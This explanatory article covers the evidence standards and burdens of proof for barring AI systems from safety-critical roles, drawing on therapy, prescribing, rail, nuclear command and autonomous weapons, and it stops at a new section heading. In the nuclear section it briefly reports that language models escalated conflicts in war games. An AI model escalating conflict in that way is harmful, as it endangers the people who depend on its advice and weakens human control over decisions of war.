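# Evidence standards for barring AI systems from safety-critical roles

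## Safety-critical roles and the ways to restrict them

Laws, regulators, buyers and developers sometimes exclude AI systems from jobs in which an error can kill or seriously injure people. An evidence standard sets which facts must support the exclusion, who must supply them and how convincing they must be. Practice varies by country and industry, and sometimes between states of the same country.

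The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed humans to make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. In Utah, the company Nolla Health announced in October 2026 that the state had authorised its software to issue first prescriptions for acne, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Doctors are to approve every prescription at the start and check only a sample by the end.

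Illinois and Utah need different evidence to justify their choices. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois licensing department, defending the ban by saying that computer programs "generate responses that harm patients". The Act itself lists no findings of harm. Because the ban covers every AI therapist on the market and any built later, justifying it would take evidence about the whole class, for instance that such systems harm clients and that no workable test separates the safe ones from the rest. Utah's choice concerns one app and one skin condition, so it needs evidence that this app mostly prescribes what doctors would and that the doctors' checks catch the exceptions.

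### Roles, tasks and advice

A safety-critical role is a job or function in which an error can directly cause death, serious injury or comparable large-scale harm. The risk can vary widely within a single role. Prescribing, for example, covers relatively harmless treatments such as acne cream as well as riskier drugs such as flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. A Utah pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions at first included flecainide, but the state later removed it, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

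Whoever holds a role makes the decisions, notices unusual cases and answers for the result. A task is a bounded piece of that work. Illinois applies this distinction to therapy. A therapist there may delegate scheduling, billing and maintaining client records to AI, but not conversation with clients.

An advisory tool produces output that another party must act on. Much of the machine learning in medical imaging works this way, with a doctor remaining responsible for the patient. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) notes that this arrangement fits poorly with most safety engineering, where the maker must demonstrate safety before deployment without relying on a person to intervene.

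Engineers also care about where in a machine the AI sits. ISO/IEC (2024), from the two main international standards bodies, distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI used to design a safety function. On a drug pump, these could be software that decides the maximum safe dose, software that picks a dose below a limit fixed in the pump, and software that helped write the pump's code. A rule against "AI in infusion pumps" would cover all three, though only the software that decides the maximum has no safeguard between its errors and the patient. *In Engineering, an AI Regulation Scalpel Is Better Than a Broad-Ban Sword*, by Albee, a vice president at the design firm Stantec, makes a related case for structural engineering. Albee would have regulators name the critical components that a human must verify and leave the other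 calculations unrestricted.

### Four options for one job

A hospital might use software to set its patients' doses of heparin, an intravenous blood thinner. Too much heparin can cause fatal bleeding, and too little can let a clot reach the lungs.

A categorical bar is a rule that excludes every member of a defined class of AI systems from a role, however well a given member performs. For example, a rule might prohibit any machine-learning system from setting or changing a heparin dose, even one that had outperformed every doctor in the hospital. Such a rule is easy to apply because an inspector only has to establish what kind of software is running, but its effect depends heavily on how the drafters define the class. Hospitals already adjust heparin with printed charts and simple formulas, and a loose definition of "AI" could cover the same formula once someone entered it into a spreadsheet.

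Under individual qualification, a regulator admits a specific AI system to a role after examining it for that role. The regulator might test version 4.2 of one company's program on old cases, then on a single hospital ward, and admit only that program. A competitor's product would need its own examination even if it were built in much the same way.

Performance-based certification makes approval depend on a stated safety outcome, whatever technology the applicant uses. The regulator might require that a set share of patients reach the target clotting range within a day, and set a limit on major bleeds. The same test would apply to a neural network and to nurses using a chart.

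Under human supervision, the system does the work while a person checks it or can stop it. For example, the software proposes a dose, and the pump changes only after a pharmacist confirms it. Much of the evidence then has to be about how often the pharmacist catches a wrong dose at the end of a night shift, with forty confirmations waiting.

Real schemes combine these options. Utah qualifies one product at a time and has doctors supervise it, less closely as results come in. Supervision makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a good record reflects the work of both the software and the doctor. Nobody can tell from that record how the software would do alone unless someone logs the software's proposals before the doctor corrects them.

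### Who can impose a bar

A legislature can write a bar into statute, as Illinois did. It is the most visible route, and usually only another statute undoes it.

Where a product needs approval before use, a regulator can keep an AI system out by refusing approval or by delaying it, even through inaction, without writing a rule that names AI or defending a finding about it. Developers learn of this obstacle at different times in different industries. The National Academies committee contrasted the US Federal Aviation Administration, which generally works with a developer from early on, with the road-safety agency NHTSA, which more often gets involved near the end.

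Technical standards can also exclude AI, as they do on the railways. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that railways use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical, because the standards are so strict. Those standards grade each function by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Level 4, which covers the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes, requires dangerous failures to occur less than once in 100 million hours, or about once in 100,000 years at the strict end of the level. The Alstom team observe that AI models are typically built to reach 80 to 99% accuracy. The two measures are only loosely comparable, because accuracy counts mistakes per decision while the standard counts hazards per hour, and a mistake becomes a hazard only if nothing downstream catches it. Even so, a model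 that made one decision an hour at 99% accuracy would err about every four days.

The standards' method for software poses a second difficulty for AI. Engineers rely on measured failure rates for hardware, but for software they follow prescribed development techniques, which grow more rigorous with each level. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that this approach does not carry over to machine learning because a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, finds the same gap and concludes that developers will have to fill it with other kinds of safety argument.

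A standard can discourage AI without prohibiting it. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries derive their own standards from it. Its 2010 edition marks AI used to correct faults as "not recommended" above level 1. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post for Analog Devices from about 2018, cites this entry as guidance on AI in general. An engineer may depart from the recommendation with a reason that the assessor accepts, but in a cautious industry the effect may be much the same as a prohibition.

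A purchaser can write an exclusion into its tender. The hospital in the heparin example could decline to buy without owing the vendor published reasons. One hospital's refusal leaves others free to buy, but a defence ministry that is a product's only customer can close the whole market. The developer can also forbid a use in its terms of service. It often knows the system's weaknesses better than anyone else, but it also has to consider its own liability, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a ban in the terms reflects evidence of danger or just a lawyer's caution.

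Some rules bar AI without mentioning it. A rule that an airliner must carry two pilots excludes an AI copilot, and prescribing laws that assume a licensed human exclude software. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls Utah's first pilot program a significant departure from traditional state controls on medical practice, although it covers only routine prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy observes that an old rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm its drafters had in mind. Such a rule is not necessarily wrong, but nobody weighed evidence about AI when writing it, so anyone who defends it as a safety measure against AI has to supply that evidence.

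### What an approval covers

A medical licence names a person, but for an AI system someone has to decide what the approval covers. The model version, meaning one trained network with its learned values fixed, is only part of it. Two other parts matter as much: the software around the model (the instructions it receives, the records it can consult, and the limits and alarms that act on its output) and the operating conditions (the stated places, tasks, users and circumstances for which the approval holds).

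*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how the car industry divides this work between two standards. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system that contains it, while ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and the ordinary software inside it. A model cannot pass on its own because, as *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) states, safety arguments are meaningful only in the context of the broader system and its use. Under the IET guidance, developers should control versions of the hardware, data, operating system and third-party code as well as the algorithm.

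Operating conditions can be very exact. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a system that inspects photographs of welds. Its experts specified the image brightness, a rotation of no more than 30 degrees either way and a shift of no more than 5 millimetres. Test results gathered within those limits do not show how the system would perform on a photograph rotated by 45 degrees.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that each agreement covers one product from one company, and only for the tasks the agreement lists. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) holds the company to the proposal it submitted and requires written approval for any amendment. Doctronic could originally leave the first stage of review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medications. Under the old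 count, easy renewals for one kind of drug could have moved a riskier kind past the first stage as well.

Software is harder to assess than a human applicant in some ways and easier in others. Examiners test a doctor on a small sample of medicine and infer the rest, because people who can pass a pharmacology exam can nearly always also see that a patient has turned blue. That inference is unsafe for software. A flaw in a model version is also present in every copy at once, whereas a doctor's blind spot endangers only that doctor's patients. The product can change overnight under the same name, because a hospital's vendor may rent its model from another company that updates it. However, an examiner can freeze a version, run it through ten thousand old cases and repeat the test after every change, which would be impractical with a doctor.

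Most safety standards already require new testing and certification when a system changes, and the National Academies committee expects machine learning to need more of both. This is a considerable burden, and a developer may put off fixing a known fault if every retraining reopens the approval. But an approval that extends to future versions covers systems that nobody has examined.

### Imposing, keeping and lifting a bar

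AI systems are often barred from a safety-critical role before there is much experience of using them in it. The evidence for a bar may be accidents in similar uses, poor test results, or a reasoned argument that the available tests would miss the dangerous failures.

Keeping the bar also requires evidence that the original reason for it still applies to the systems now available. That evidence quickly becomes outdated. The IEC 61508 entry on AI dates from 2010, before the rise of modern deep learning. A third edition was still in development in November 2026, and the IEC says its scope will include a clarification on AI. The Illinois Act has no expiry date and no provision for review.

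To lift a bar, someone normally has to show that a particular system, or a class of systems under stated conditions, does the job safely. This differs from showing that the original concern has faded, so a bar can lose its original justification before anyone has made the case for lifting it.

The bar itself may explain the lack of evidence, because nobody builds a record of real use while it stands. The evidence then has to come from old case files, simulation, software that runs silently beside a human, or places without the bar. Utah designed its programme to get around this. The state's AI office, together with the agency that regulates the profession, can relax a rule for one participant for up to 12 months at first, mainly to gather evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* has companies report how often doctors disagree with the AI and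 compare that with how often doctors disagree with each other. After eleven months, a company may use its results to argue for a change in the law. Illinois's Act has no such route, so any evidence for lifting its ban will probably have to come from other states.

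## Bars based on principle and bars based on evidence

A bar is based on evidence if it would be lifted once the AI was proven to perform better than the people it would replace. Its defenders therefore have to keep that evidence current. If the bar would stay in place despite such proof, it is based on principle, and safety data will not settle the matter. Results from other states can help lift Illinois's ban on AI therapy, for example, only if the ban is based on a belief about results.

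The wording of a rule rarely shows whether it is based on principle or evidence. The Illinois Act makes no exception for a program that outperforms therapists, which suggests a bar based on principle. But Treto, the state's licensing chief, defended it by pointing to harm to patients, and that defence would fail if the programs stopped harming them. We therefore have to look at the reasons people give for a bar, and some people can support it on principle while others support it because of the evidence.

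The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, made much the same distinction for weapons in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The paper separates objections about the limits of technology from objections "independent of technological capability". It treats the second kind as more interesting for policy because it is hard to predict how the technology will develop.

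### Nuclear launch

All five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which collects their statements. Three of the American ones differ in ways that matter:

- In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons.
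- In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".
- In May 2026, in a report ahead of the treaty's review conference, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", for both informing and executing the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The Biden–Xi sentence covers the decision to launch, Section 1638 covers carrying it out, and only the 2026 report covers the information the President relies on. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system falsely reported an incoming American missile attack. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite the incident in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* as a warning about immature systems. If an AI raised a similar false alarm today and a president believed it and launched, a human would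 still have controlled the decision. Su and colleagues find that states broadly agree on human control but have not yet defined which actions it covers.

These commitments are also fairly weak. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the Biden–Xi text was the same sentence in two readouts of a meeting, which Vaddi "wouldn't call" an agreement. Senator Schiff introduced a bill in June 2026 that would go further. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing and executing presidential decisions, including nuclear ones. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee and is not law.

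None of these texts makes an exception for an AI that outperforms people. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a joint pledge made in 2022 by the United States, Britain and France does not mention AI. Because that pledge would exclude a simple timer as firmly as a neural network, it probably does not rest on the faults of neural networks. By their wording, these are bars of principle, but the arguments people offer for them are mixed.

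Some of those arguments concern unreliability. Su and colleagues report worries that AI models are opaque, that language models have escalated conflicts in war games, and that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a model on. In September 2025, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, called language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. Anyone who relies on that assessment now would have to check it against current models.

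The shortage of crises is a harder problem to solve. To prove that an AI makes better launch decisions than presidents, testers would need cases with a known right answer, and no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Simulations can expose a system that escalates recklessly, but testers have little real experience to check the simulations against. A bar based on unreliability could last as long as one based on principle, because nobody can produce the proof that would end it.

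The argument from accountability would hold even for a flawless system. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". But this argument rules out fewer uses of AI than the argument from unreliability does. If a human makes the decision, it gives little reason to keep AI out of early warning or planning. Unreliability is a serious worry in those uses, since a president with a few minutes to decide can hardly recheck the radar.

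Officials who want AI in those supporting jobs tend to draw the line based on accountability. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether would be "profoundly wrong" because early warning stands to benefit so much. McGuire thinks the President must make the initial decision to use a nuclear weapon, but that AI may well make some of the later decisions once a nuclear war has begun. Someone concerned mainly about errors would be unlikely to draw the line between the initial decision and later ones.

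### Autonomous weapons

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Navies already use such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles, usually with a person watching who can stop the weapon. Landmines also fit the definition, which does not require AI.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. This ban depends on evidence, because it would no longer apply to a weapon once its developer showed that users can predict what it will do. The other ban would cover weapons that target people, and the draft wording in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*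 (2026) would apply it "in all circumstances".

The ICRC has given reasons based on both principle and evidence for the ban on targeting people. In its 2018 report, it argued on grounds of dignity that how a person is killed matters, including how the decision was made, even if that person is a lawful target. Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights expert, said that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". This objection would apply even to a weapon with perfect aim. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC jointly called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

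In its working paper of the same month, the ICRC argues from risk instead. It finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that police forces might adopt the weapon and that criminals or terrorists might get hold of it.

A weapon that recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do would answer the worry about combat. It would not answer the worry about criminals, and might make it worse, because an accurate weapon is more attractive to steal. The worry about criminals is entirely factual, yet proof of better performance would not defeat it, so the test needs refining. A reason counts as principled only if no evidence of any kind about consequences would defeat it, and evidence about theft and resale could defeat the worry about criminals.

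Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a different position in February 2026. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, and a lawsuit followed. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Department on reliability, but it had not accepted.

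The same statement rules out mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values". More accurate models would not resolve that objection, and Amodei's worry is partly that powerful AI is too effective at surveillance. The statement gives a separate reason for each refusal, so a critic can tell which refusal could change in response to test results.

The reliability objection is still hard to answer in practice, because Amodei did not specify what would satisfy it. His statement gives no failure rate for current models and no rate that Anthropic would accept. He also asks for "proper guardrails, which don't exist today" without describing them. The objection concerns the models of February 2026, so Anthropic would have to make the case again for each later generation or drop the restriction.

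Governments took up the wider question in Geneva in November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). An expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument", and states will decide later whether it will be legally binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

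The central legal dispute was over whether the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, not how well the weapons perform. Russia maintained that the laws do, while most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. For now the existing law applies. It prohibits any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military target, so states have to assess whether each system is reliable enough in the conditions they expect. This is closer to qualifying systems individually than to barring the whole category, except that the state that wants the weapon usually does the assessment.

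### The argument from accountability

The argument from accountability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When force kills someone, somebody must be answerable for it.
2. A machine cannot be answerable.
3. Therefore a human must make the decision.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Few people dispute the first, and the second is plausible for present systems, since punishing a program accomplishes nothing. But together they show only that a human must answer for the decision, and a person can answer for a decision without having made it. The commander who activated the weapon could answer for what it does, and the manufacturer for a malfunction. The ICRC accepted in its 2018 report that this approach deals with legal responsibility "to some extent". Schiff's bill would likewise make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, "regardless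 of the degree to which artificial intelligence contributed".

To save the argument, its defenders must add the premise that people can properly answer only for attacks they specifically intended. The ICRC report explains why autonomy makes such specific intent difficult. A soldier with an ordinary weapon chooses to attack a particular armoured vehicle at a particular place and time. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a technical description of a vehicle, an area and a length of time, without knowing which vehicle the weapon will hit. If it hits an ambulance, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that the commander knew or intended that it would.

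The extra premise is too strong as a general rule. The owner of a dangerous dog can be liable for a bite they never wanted. Responsibility usually depends more on whether the person could have foreseen the danger and prevented it, and that depends on the weapon. A commander who switches on a well-understood system for ten minutes over empty sea can reasonably answer for the result. It is much less clear that anyone could answer for a system that keeps learning while it roams a city for a week. The ICRC describes predictability and reliability as ways of connecting human intent to the consequences of an attack. The argument from accountability therefore depends on evidence about how well users can predict the system.

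Naming a commander can also produce a scapegoat. Under Schiff's bill, the designated commander is the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system, who may be far from the fighting. Blaming that officer doesn't reduce errors unless the officer can control the weapon. The bill therefore also requires the commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", but whether human supervisors catch errors is a separate empirical question.

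The reply that an operator could answer for the machine is much weaker for nuclear launch, because a mistaken launch may leave no court or electorate to hold anyone to account. The better argument there is about authority, the other half of Cotton's phrase. The public entrusts this power to a particular officeholder, and neither a developer nor an operator can stand in for that person. Even this argument may not require a human at every step. Vaddi imagines a president approving one strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit the individual targets. No American nuclear delivery system works this way today.

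### Factual premises and mixed reasons

Bars based on principle also depend on facts. The argument from dignity assumes that a human attacker contributes something a machine does not. According to the ICRC, a person can hold fire even when the target fits the description and the attack would be lawful. That is true of a sniper with time to look, but less so of an artillery crew firing at map coordinates. If people in a given role hardly ever exercise this choice, barring machines from that role protects less than the argument suggests.

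Shanahan argues that only humans should make launch decisions, partly because they have abilities that "cannot be replicated by machines". The first ability listed is deductive reasoning, which AI systems can already do. The list also includes moral judgment, where the claim is harder to check because people disagree about what would count as a machine having it. McGuire supports a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons partly because they might add little military value, a factual estimate that could turn out wrong. Public opinion can also serve as evidence. Where no treaty applies, a long-standing clause in the laws of war protects people under "the dictates of the public conscience", and the ICRC cites opinion polls as a possible sign of what those dictates are.

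A bar defended on both principle and evidence is hard to challenge, because its defenders can switch between the two without showing that either justifies it alone. Suppose a developer shows in trials that its autonomous weapon recognises surrender better than infantry do. A defender of a ban can reply that machines should not decide to kill people anyway. If a critic then objects that a shell fired at map coordinates shows its victims no more respect than an algorithm does, the defender can go back to the danger to civilians. Both reasons may be sound, and everyone may be arguing in good faith. The ICRC position paper, by contrast, explicitly leaves ethics and accountability outside its scope and argues from law and predictability.

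One remedy is to ask which reason would be enough by itself, and how wide a bar it would support. Dignity supports a ban on targeting people but gives little reason to ban strikes on an empty radar station. Unreliability is also a reason to ban strikes on some objects. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and is back in civilian use before the weapon strikes. The part of a ban that rests on unreliability should be lifted for a system that can reliably tell the difference, while the part that rests on dignity would stay in place.

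## Who must prove what, and how surely

If a ban rests on unreliability, someone must establish whether a given system is reliable, and one side must lose if the evidence is inconclusive. Lawyers address both problems with the two duties that make up the burden of proof. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to make the question worth deciding. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before the decision-maker may act on it.

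The burden of producing evidence and the burden of proving the case can fall on different parties. Suppose a pharmacists' association asks a regulator to bar the heparin software. The regulator could make the vendor hand over its test results but leave the association to prove that the software is dangerous. If the results were ambiguous, the software would stay in use, whereas it would be barred if the vendor had to prove it safe.

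The burden of persuasion matters most when little is known. Once a program has been used to dose 100,000 patients and major bleeds have halved, it will probably be approved whichever side has the burden. When the program is new, there is no such record, so the side with the burden loses by default.

### The case for putting the burden on the developer

The developer controls most of the information. It knows what data it trained the system on and which tests the system failed, while an outsider may see only the finished product. If regulators have to prove danger, a developer also has a reason not to look for faults, because regulators can't prove a fault that nobody has found. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, add that AI firms often have far more resources than the authorities that supervise them.

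The developer profits from deployment, while patients and bystanders bear much of the harm, so it seems fair for the developer to pay for the tests. It can always decide that a product isn't worth testing.

Drug and aviation law already put the burden of proof on the company. A drug maker must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and an aircraft maker must show that a design meets the safety rules before airlines can fly it. Regulators took the same approach in recent decisions on warning beacons for driverless trucks and on airliners with fewer than two pilots at the controls.

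In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose a similar rule for the most advanced AI. A regulator would name categories of risk and set an acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that they keep the risk below it. The paper's illustrative limit is 1 in 100,000 both for AI-enabled biological weapons and for losing control of an AI system. The evidence would come from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and from the company's practices, such as how it protects the model from theft.

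Under this proposal, a clean record is not enough. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose rocket seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman argued that those flights did not guarantee that later ones would be safe, because nobody fully understood the erosion. This is a good reason to require more than an absence of accidents, though the paper's main precedent, nuclear power, shows how much more can be required. Reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They can calculate that figure from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but machine learning has no comparable method.

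Malgieri and Pasquale would make high-risk AI unlawful until its provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They argue that if regulators wait for problems to appear, every option they have left may cause harm. Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, after many people had come to rely on them, and the loss distressed some users. Malgieri and Pasquale think Italy was right to act, but they also think that requiring proof before release would have avoided the dilemma.

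They acknowledge that the standard "may not seem administrable now" and suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices. They mention a possible trigger of an AI system affecting more than a million people. This approach may suit privacy or discrimination, but company size is a poor guide in safety-critical roles because a small vendor's drug pump can kill as easily as a large vendor's.

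### The case for putting it on whoever wants the bar

While a good heparin-dosing program waits for approval, some patients suffer bleeds or clots that it would have prevented. Nobody can tell which patients these are, whereas a patient whom the program overdoses can be identified and may sue. A regulator that fears blame will therefore tend to ask for too much proof.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer also protects whoever already does the job. Hospitals never had to test their dosing charts in the trials they might now demand of software. Illinois therapists have a financial interest in excluding a competitor, whatever the merits of the ban. Large AI companies can also benefit, since they can afford trials that would bankrupt a start-up.

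Critics also object that nobody can prove a negative. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, want to prohibit AI development above a set level of computing power unless developers show that it is safe. Yet they concede that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If they are right, the rule would in practice ban all such development. The problem is less severe for a system with a narrow job. A vendor cannot prove that its software will never choose a harmful dose, but it may be able to prove that harmful doses are rarer than some limit. Demanding certainty makes the task impossible, but a regulator can put the burden of proof on developers without demanding it.

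The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a more general criticism, aimed at the precautionary principle, the idea common in environmental law that governments should act against a possible danger before science has established it. Its strongest form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this version "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. It would forbid the heparin software because the software might overdose someone, but it would also forbid banning the software because doctors using charts overdose people too.

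In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts some precaution, agreeing that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance.

The criticism succeeds against a rule that tells governments to guard against every risk at once. It is weaker against a rule that names one risk and one party, such as the rule that a drug maker must prove a drug is safe before selling it. That rule gives clear instructions because it leaves out the patients who die without the drug, and Sunstein is right that someone has to count those deaths.

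### The benzene decision

In American law, who must prove what, and how surely, depends largely on what Congress wrote. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace air limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was to treat no level of a cancer-causing substance as safe unless industry proved that it was. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980.

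Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. The party that proposes a rule ordinarily has the burden of proof in agency proceedings. Congress had moved that burden to industry in some other laws on toxic substances, but not in the one OSHA was applying. Stevens also worried that OSHA's policy could impose enormous costs for little benefit, because thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected to cause cancer.

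An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate but did not find either that the true number was higher or that two deaths would justify the rule.

The agency's burden was lighter than it may sound. The opinion gave examples but set no figure for a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well. OSHA did not have to wait for deaths, and it could lean towards overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. Justice Powell, who did not join this part of the opinion, added that an agency may rely on expert judgment where no method can produce a reasonable number. He still agreed that OSHA had the burden and had not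 met it.

A regulator that wanted to remove AI from workplaces under the same statute would probably need to find that particular uses are dangerous. A general policy of treating all AI as unsafe until proven safe would repeat OSHA's mistake. The decision matters much less where Congress has required approval before sale, as it has for new drugs. The decision also concerned a chemical that industry had used for decades, so there were deaths to count. A regulator that had to prove significant risk from a new AI system might have only tests and analogies as evidence.

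### A federal rule that stops use by default

The US government has put the burden of proof for much of its own AI on the agencies that use it. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Vought (2025) gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. They had to stop using any that still lacked those safeguards on 3 April 2026. National security systems are exempt.

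AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including traffic control, the movements of robots that could seriously injure people, and the diagnosis and treatment of patients. Unless an official rebuts the presumption in writing, the agency must test the system before deployment and have someone who did not help develop it review an impact assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight.

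An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. Small, short pilots are largely exempt.

The burden on agencies is closer to a burden of production than a burden of persuasion. They must run tests and write documents, but the memorandum sets no maximum failure rate for a system. They also don't have to convince anyone outside the agency. An agency official accepts the risk, and the chief AI officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI.

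The default has stopped some uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported answers from some of them in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short of the requirements. Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact uses and documented its safeguards for 90 others, including tools that help review colonoscopies. However, the Environmental Protection Agency was still operating one use that had not met every requirement, and five departments had published no update.

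Agencies have more often avoided the safeguards by deciding that the rule did not apply. They labelled 445 uses high-impact in the 2025 inventory, according to GovExec (2026). They exempted another 110 that are presumed high-impact under the memorandum, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The health department labelled two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, while Veterans Affairs labelled 59%, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*

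Some of the exemptions look reasonable. The Energy Department, for example, took the label off Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. Others are impossible to assess. Customs and Border Protection removed the label from an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had published, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

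Agencies often argue that the AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision because a person makes it. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel office endorsed a version of this argument in August 2026. The office advised that software that helps evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. Hiring is not a safety-critical role, but the same argument could exempt the heparin software whenever a pharmacist confirms the dose. The hospital would then not have to provide evidence of how carefully the pharmacist checks.

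Waivers, by contrast, were rare. The Energy Department had one of the few in April 2026, for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver, which requires yearly renewals and reports, if it can avoid the rule with a two-sentence explanation.

Waivers may become more important at Homeland Security because its revised AI policy lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the policy's outright prohibitions (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Critics quoted there object that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's yearly renewals should still apply to high-impact uses.

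Stopping by default also has a downside. Homeland Security has retired a Coast Guard tool, in use since September 2024, that detected people in distress in the water. It is unclear whether the memorandum played any part in that decision, but if the tool worked, some people in distress may now be worse off.

### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

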